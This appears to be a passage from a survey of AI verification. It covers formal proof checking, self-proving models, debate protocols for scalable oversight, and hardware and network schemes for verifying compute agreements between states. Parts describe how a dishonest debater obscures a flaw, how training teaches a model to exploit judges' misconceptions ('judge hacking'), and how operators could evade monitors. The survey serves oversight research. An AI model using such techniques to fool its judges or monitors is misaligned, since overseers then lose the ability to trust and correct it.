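Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. Even running the checker can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard could check that it compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

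Checking a proof in Lean does not check the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, but a mathematician who wants to learn from it can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is correct.

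The same translation problem arises outside mathematics. Suppose a user asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it works. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Somebody has to notice when this requirement is missing, because a proof checker only checks whether the proof establishes the statement it is given.

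### Models that prove their own answers

A general-purpose proof checker is not always necessary. For some tasks a much simpler verifier is enough, and developers can train a model to satisfy it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model $P$ self-proving to degree $\beta$ if

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } P\text{'s answer to } x] \ge \beta,$$

where $x$ is a random question from the usual range and $V$ is a verifier that may question the model before deciding. The verifier must be sound, with a chance of at most $s$ of accepting a wrong answer to any question from any model. It follows that the model is right at least $\beta - s$ of the time.

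The bound $s$ holds for every question, including those an attacker picks. High average accuracy is a much weaker guarantee, because a model that is right 99% of the time may be wrong on the one question a user cares about, and an attacker could deliberately pick that question. The value $\beta$ is still an average, so the model may fail to prove a right answer, but the user then knows to look elsewhere.

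Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, with the numbers 3 and −2 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that $3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6$. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so $s$ is zero.

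The researchers used three methods to train a small transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In the first, transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. The second, reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights only when the verifier accepts the model's own answer and proof. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so they used it after transcript learning. The third method adds intermediate steps of the standard calculation to the proofs that the model imitates.

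| Training method | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 1,000 answers from the last model, a user could rely completely on about 960. Of the remaining 40, about 26 would be right and 14 wrong, and the user would have to check all 40 some other way.

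Anyone can compute a greatest common divisor with a short program, so the experiment shows only that the training works. Each new task also needs its own verifier. Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted this kind of reinforcement learning for large language models. However, the guarantee for each answer holds only if the verifier is sound, and a program's test suite usually is not, because a faulty program can pass every test.

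When nobody can write a verifier, developers can try to train one. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write solutions to maths problems that a much smaller model could check. They also trained models to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker, so that it learned to reject them. The solutions became easier to follow, but the models solved fewer problems correctly than models trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solution so that it is easier to check. The researchers judged the improvement in legibility only qualitatively and left tests with human readers for later. There is also no known bound on how often a new kind of wrong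 answer will fool a trained checker.

### When the answer is itself a model

A hospital might pay a company for a model that reads scans and want to know whether it is nearly as good as it could be. In 2021 Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff proposed PAC verification for this situation (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The verifier should accept a model $h$ only if, with high probability,

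$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L(h') + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the error rate and $\mathcal{H}$ is an agreed family of models. Unlike a proof of training, this shows how good the model is, whatever procedure produced it.

The verifier saves work by having the prover label most of the data. It mixes in some examples whose labels it already knows, and the prover can't tell which. If the prover mislabels 1% of the data, a verifier using 300 such examples will catch it about 95% of the time. The exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, but *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) introduces certificates that a trainer can produce once and any user can check later.

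The number of labels is still a problem when each one requires an experiment. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the example of a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. Their method extends refereed delegation to this choice and uses two competing provers, at least one of them honest:

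1. The verifier picks random proteins and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports what the two models predict and what really happens.
3. If the reports differ, the verifier picks one point of disagreement and checks it with a single experiment.
4. The verifier discards the reports of the prover who was wrong and uses the other's to choose the model with fewer errors.

Testing on random proteins is of little use if both models are very accurate. If one errs on one input in a million and the other on two in a million, the verifier would need millions of inputs to notice a difference. In a harder version of the protocol, the provers help the verifier draw random inputs from only those on which the models disagree, in a way that exposes a prover who tampers with the selection. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate is then at most $1 + \varepsilon$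 times the better model's, and the verifier still needs only one experiment.

Without special knowledge of the models, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no general method avoids this.

### Debate before a human judge

Some questions, such as whether a plan is wise or a large program is safe to install, have no agreed formal statement, so a person has to judge the answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

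The idea comes from complexity theory. If an AI claims that the first player can force a win in a long board game, the judge can have it play first against a second AI and see who wins. If both play perfectly, the first AI wins exactly when its claim is true. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way.

Debate between two AIs can handle the same class of problems that a single prover can handle by the theorem IP = PSPACE. But the single-prover protocols need to turn the whole computation into polynomials, and there is no formula for a person's judgement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that can only be queried. IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that use an arbitrary oracle, but the theorem about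 debate does. However, debate also assumes that one of the two AIs argues for the truth.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AIs could help a judge check software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, the second objects to a step that uses a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

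### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The original theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which subclaim is false. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it arose without prompting in experiments.

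*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent. The debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large program, that means explaining every part of the code in advance, which loses much of the saving.

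The 2025 protocol changes the second debater's job. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the second debater, called the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims and one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each one a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't reliably point to a bad estimate, so it gains nothing by challenging them. The estimates also don't support the conclusion, because 100 subclaims can each be 99% likely even if one of them is always false. So the estimator wins without finding the flaw, using computation comparable to the prover's.

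A true argument that needs all 100 subclaims would lose in the same way. An honest prover must therefore find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities change slightly. For a program, this might mean running many overlapping tests, so that the evidence remains good even if a few are unreliable. The prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the protocol rejects those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it.

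### Rewinding a single AI

Assuming that one debater is truthful may be unwise when the concern is that no AI can be trusted. In 2026, *How to Avoid Debate* introduced protocols that use one untrusted prover and apply to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements in them change. Guan and colleagues made such checks more efficient by letting the verifier rewind the prover, which the verifier of an ordinary proof cannot do. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. The verifier actually carries out this rewinding, whereas in Schnorr's protocol it was only a thought experiment for defining knowledge.

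The prover makes every small judgement in the computation and proves that the final result follows from them. The verifier then asks a person to check a random sample of the judgements. If a wrong result requires more than 5% of them to be false, checking 90 catches it about 99% of the time. Rewinding the model before each question stops it from adapting its answer to earlier questions, so the verifier doesn't need a Merkle tree or any other cryptography. But the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

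Guan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier in place of the human judge. For a computation with 67 million judgements, the verifier typically needed about 76 of them and took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. The method doesn't suit a question that depends on a single fact, such as whether one page in a company's records shows that it broke the law, because changing one judgement would change the result.

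### Experiments with real judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker language models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems whose true answers the researchers could check. The stronger model argued for its answer either alone or alongside a critic that could agree or object. Adding the critic raised a score that weights right and wrong answers equally by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models, and had no measurable effect in the other two.

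The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and when the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge did much less checking of its own once it had seen a critique. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent critique. This is weak support for the theory, whose power comes from narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

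People may judge differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five experiments with 507 people, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The subject may explain why this differs from the result of Elasky and colleagues, since a judge can test an objection to a program by working through an example but has to weigh claims about a discovery.

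Most people who use AI today hear from only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges made more mistakes with a single adviser, which was assigned the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised AI became stronger.

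### How far the analogy holds

In an interactive proof, the verifier applies its rules without error, and anyone can calculate the chance that it accepts a false statement, which is not possible for a human judge. Adding judges, like adding providers in refereed delegation, helps only if they err independently. If they share a misconception, 25 judges are no better than one. Training an AI to win debates encourages it to look for such misconceptions, a behavior researchers call judge hacking.

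Supporters of debate reply that the theorems don't require a formal definition of "wise" or "safe". The theorems take the judge's answers to small questions as given, and the goal of the debate is to reach the conclusion those answers imply, which the judge couldn't work out alone. This answers the objection that many questions have no formal statement, but the result can only be as good as the judge's answers.

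Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer the objection that judges make mistakes by saying that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Their stability condition rejects such arguments. Robust computations tolerate mistakes for a similar reason. Both approaches work well when errors are small or scattered, but neither protects against a bias that affects most of the judgements in an argument.

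Debate is also mainly a training method, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim for a model that answers almost all questions correctly, not for a guarantee on each answer. An occasional wrong verdict therefore does limited harm, but a consistent bias in the verdicts does more, because training rewards the model every time it exploits the bias.

The analogy therefore fits best when two AIs can narrow their dispute to something the judge can look up, such as the version of a software library. If they disagree about whether a new model will stay safe over ten years, they may narrow the dispute to a forecast that nobody can check yet, and the judge can then only pick the answer that sounds more plausible.

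## Verification between rival companies and states

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Each must then show the other that it has complied, without revealing its weights, data or code. The methods described so far check a computation or answer that somebody has disclosed, so they can't show that no undisclosed training took place. FlashProve could prove that a data centre answered a million requests today, but the operator might have used the same chips overnight to train a secret model.

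Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that they have the required properties, such as a passing test score. It also has to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Evidence about undeclared work has to come from the machines, the buildings and the people in them.

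Verification is easier between rival companies in the same country, because a regulator can demand records from both and punish a refusal, and both may already rely on the same chip maker. Rival states have no regulator above them, and each may distrust the other's chip makers, so most designs are intended for verification between states.

### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

Arms inspectors face a similar conflict when they want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, because its design is secret. Earlier systems used electronics that analysed the warhead's radiation and displayed only a pass or a fail, so both sides had to trust the electronics. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that does not require this trust.

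The owner places the warhead between a source of neutrons and a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent that, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with the count that is missing behind a genuine warhead. In this made-up example, each detector would count about 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
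|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preset count | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| Neutrons passing a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake with less metal in the middle | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a flat reading that the inspector could have predicted, so the reading reveals nothing about the design. Neutron counts vary randomly, here by about 32 in either direction, but the fake adds 200 to the count, which is far outside that range.

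The owner could still load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the owner has to prepare two sets that are meant to be identical, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the inspected object and which goes behind a reference warhead. If one set suits the fake, it has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference, where it gives an uneven reading. A cheating owner would pass ten such tests less than once in 1,000 attempts.

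The inspector needs a reason to believe the reference is genuine, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. An honest mistake, such as placing the warhead slightly off-centre, could also produce an uneven reading that leaks part of the design. The test can't reveal how many other warheads the owner has hidden.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

For AI, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that covers undeclared training on known chips:

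1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and hashes the piece of a model's weights in its memory. The chip keeps the hash, and the owner stores the weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every hash they find, the developer must supply a transcript of a run that produced those weights. The two sides then test whether the transcript is genuine, for example with the memorisation test, without showing the developer's data to the verifier.

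A chip must hash its weights at unpredictable moments, because otherwise its owner could swap in harmless weights just before each one. If the chip took part in a forbidden run, the developer can explain the resulting hash only by admitting the run or forging a convincing transcript.

The larger the share of chips a forbidden run needs, the fewer inspections it takes to catch. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s. A run of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 of them, or 4%. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will hold evidence after a month. About 60 random inspections a year would then have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these chips. A run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would need only ten chips for a year, and the same chance of catching it would require about 24,000 inspections.

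Assuming there were 10 million chips, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect runs of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. That still seems affordable for a treaty between major powers.

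A larger gap in the scheme is that its guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner submits. Climate models and other scientific programs run on the same chips, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell them apart from training, so some chips would have to stay exempt. The verifier must also trust the chip maker to approve only software that saves the hashes. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

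### Hashing the traffic

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design that monitors the cables instead of the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published it as a working draft. For a data centre that answers users' requests, it works as follows:

1. Engineers group the AI chips into units of perhaps a few hundred. Each unit's only connection to the outside passes through a network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic.
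2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, without interpreting it, and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap leaks nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes down what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
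5. The room holds at least three small computer clusters. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster compares the traffic with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks that the rules allowed the model and its use.
6. If the clusters agree, both sides receive a verdict that contains little more than the hashes in question. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

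Both sides can trust the room without trusting each other's chips, because the only parts they both have to trust are simple optical ones. A fibre splitter, for instance, can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya argues that researchers should stop trying to build processors that two rival states would both trust. Arms control researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

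Even the clusters' fastest chips don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer gives such a chip the inputs of a computation but not the output the owner claimed, then compares the chip's output with the claimed one. Because a compromised chip never receives the claimed output, it can't fake a match.

If computing clusters become too hard to secure, verification could rely on zero-knowledge proofs instead. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, in a fleet of 200,000 that handles 17 billion requests a day, could prove about 11,000 requests a day with the 2024 system zkLLM. A day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, a limit of nearly 5 million requests. A month of clean results would lower the limit to about 150,000 a day if violations were spread evenly. That would be enough to rule out mass use of a banned model, but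 a state that needed only a few hundred answers for a weapons programme could easily escape detection.

Training is harder to monitor than answering requests because the chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap much faster cables, and engineers don't yet know whether they can tap those cables cheaply.

### Unexplained output

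Replaying declared work doesn't rule out that a chip also did other work when it would otherwise have been idle. One answer is that hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes measuring how well the declared computation predicts each piece of output, because more predictable output leaves less room for smuggled data.

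Results could also leak through radio signals, sound or the power cables. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not to stop them entirely. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, while a short written answer would take a few seconds. The method is therefore much better at stopping a state from secretly training a model for use elsewhere than at stopping it from secretly asking a model questions.

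### Filling the memory

The verifier can also leave no room for hidden work by sending a machine enough random data to fill all its memory, then asking for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can answer reliably only if it has kept everything. If the owner has held back 10% of the memory for a secret model, a few dozen requests will almost certainly expose this.

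The owner might store the missing data on another machine and fetch it when asked. To prevent this, the verifier sets a deadline. Reading a machine's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds, and reading from the fastest disks takes about three microseconds or more. However, Cankaya knows of no experiment in which measurements from a point on the network have distinguished one server's memory from another's.

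Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. A secret training run would lose its progress, and the owner would have to bring the weights back in through the tapped cable. Clearing a whole unit's working memory takes tens of minutes and its disks take hours, so a verifier could do this only occasionally. Between wipes, the verifier could use smaller challenges to confirm that the declared model is where the owner says it is.

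### Power meters

A power meter can show that chips were busy when the owner claims they were idle. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, such sensors provide an estimate of a data centre's total computing, and the verifier checks whether the declared work adds up to it. If a site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts but its declared work should need only 7, the owner has to explain what the other 3 were for.

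A dishonest owner would try to make the declared work look more demanding than it was, for instance by claiming that it ran inefficient software. The verifier therefore needs to estimate how efficiently the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. A meter also measures only total power, so a hidden job that uses 1% of it would probably be smaller than the error in the estimate.

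### Can software alone rule out training?

A treaty might let companies keep serving their existing models while banning the training of new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives compliance with such a rule as an example of a claim that verification should support. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), advisers wrote that verifying how computing is divided between training and inference is possible now or will be soon.

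Software can tell whether a machine is training a model or running inference, provided nobody has falsified its readings. A model's weights stay the same while it answers requests and change at every step of training, so identical hashes of the weights taken at different times are evidence of inference. Cankaya also describes a demonstration in which an AI agent based on Claude judged whether a machine was training from its power use, memory use and temperature.

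But the owner controls the machine on which the software runs. With enough physical access, the owner can defeat the chip's protections and feed the software false readings. The owner can also connect chips that the software doesn't track. Rival states therefore can't rely on software alone. They would need at least a count of the chips and a physical measurement that the owner can't forge. Between a company and its own regulator, software backed by surprise inspections might be enough.

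The distinction between inference and training is also of limited use, because much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. A site that ran only inference could still produce training data for a hidden cluster. This is one reason to record what the chips output and for whom, as the MIRI design does, instead of only how the owner divided chip time between inference and training.

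### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues combine technical and human evidence in six layers. A complete version of any layer is meant to be enough by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own records of their work | Requires a trusted supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
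| Power meters and other sensors | Total use, compared with reruns of declared work | Needs separate trusted clusters for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

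Adding layers helps most if they fail independently, as with providers in refereed delegation. The technical layers are not completely independent, because the taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse what they record.

They expect the human layers to be available with relatively little preparation, but think states could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about the technology. They think states that made a serious effort could verify rules on data centres "within a few years". Their scheme needs special-purpose devices in each data centre, plus one data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse secret data. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, mainly for political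 reasons.

Scher and Thiergart give more attention to methods that need no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report covers three goals: locating chips, verifying that those chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. For each goal, human inspectors could do some of the work before automatic methods are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

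The main disagreement is about what to build first. Baker and colleagues include security features in AI chips as one of their layers. Cankaya wants devices that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, because new chips take years and neither side would trust them. I find that argument convincing for rival states, but the timescale is a design goal that nobody has met yet. The plain-language article *If you can't trust then verify* reports Cankaya's caution that many pieces still need extensive work.

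### Secret data centres

Even perfect monitoring of known sites does not rule out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitored data centres than on hidden ones. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that limit could do about $10^{26}$ operations in a year, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

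Public records leave a lot of room for such sites. The research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but this doesn't always reveal where they are. The share is low partly because Epoch focuses on large, visible sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably locate more.

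The usual proposal is to track chips from the factory. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors follow every new chip to a monitored site, they only have to search for chips sold before the agreement, which matter less as they age. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking chips and monitoring known sites would keep working as that number falls, but finding hidden sites would become intractable.

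### Spies, suppliers and false alarms

A monitoring device in a rival's data centre could obviously be used for spying. In the MIRI design, the owner sees everything that leaves the tap, and the owner's equipment re-sends the signal to remove any data hidden in the light or the timing. The sealed room is riskier because the verifier's computers handle actual weights and customers' conversations there. A device can leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

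Neither side can be sure of its own devices either. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can weaken a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no circuits and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. As with attested hardware, using several suppliers reduces the risk.

A check could also fail by accident. If the verifier treats every hardware fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheats will blame faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps that reveal progressively more information until they can identify the cause. Such a procedure favours the verifier over time, since a cheating state has to escape detection every time it cheats.

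### Pilots and promises in 2026

The equipment is at the small-trial stage. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including failures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with checks on exported chips, which would help enforce existing US rules and test the methods for later agreements.

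States could verify an AI pause without waiting for the technology, but it would cost more. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre is much easier to verify than one that may run only certain programs, but its owner loses all the income from it. Verification technology would let data centres reopen.

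In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They said the world lacks the means to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The request came from individuals and did not commit any company to anything.

Governments have since made promises, but none has a published method of verification. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither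 side has explained how this will work.

The White House also reached an accord with AI companies in September. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that it carries no penalties and relies on the companies to police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor hired by a company can reassure that company's government, but a foreign rival has little reason to believe the findings. As of early December 2026, no government or leading AI company appears to have promised to let a rival check how it uses its chips.
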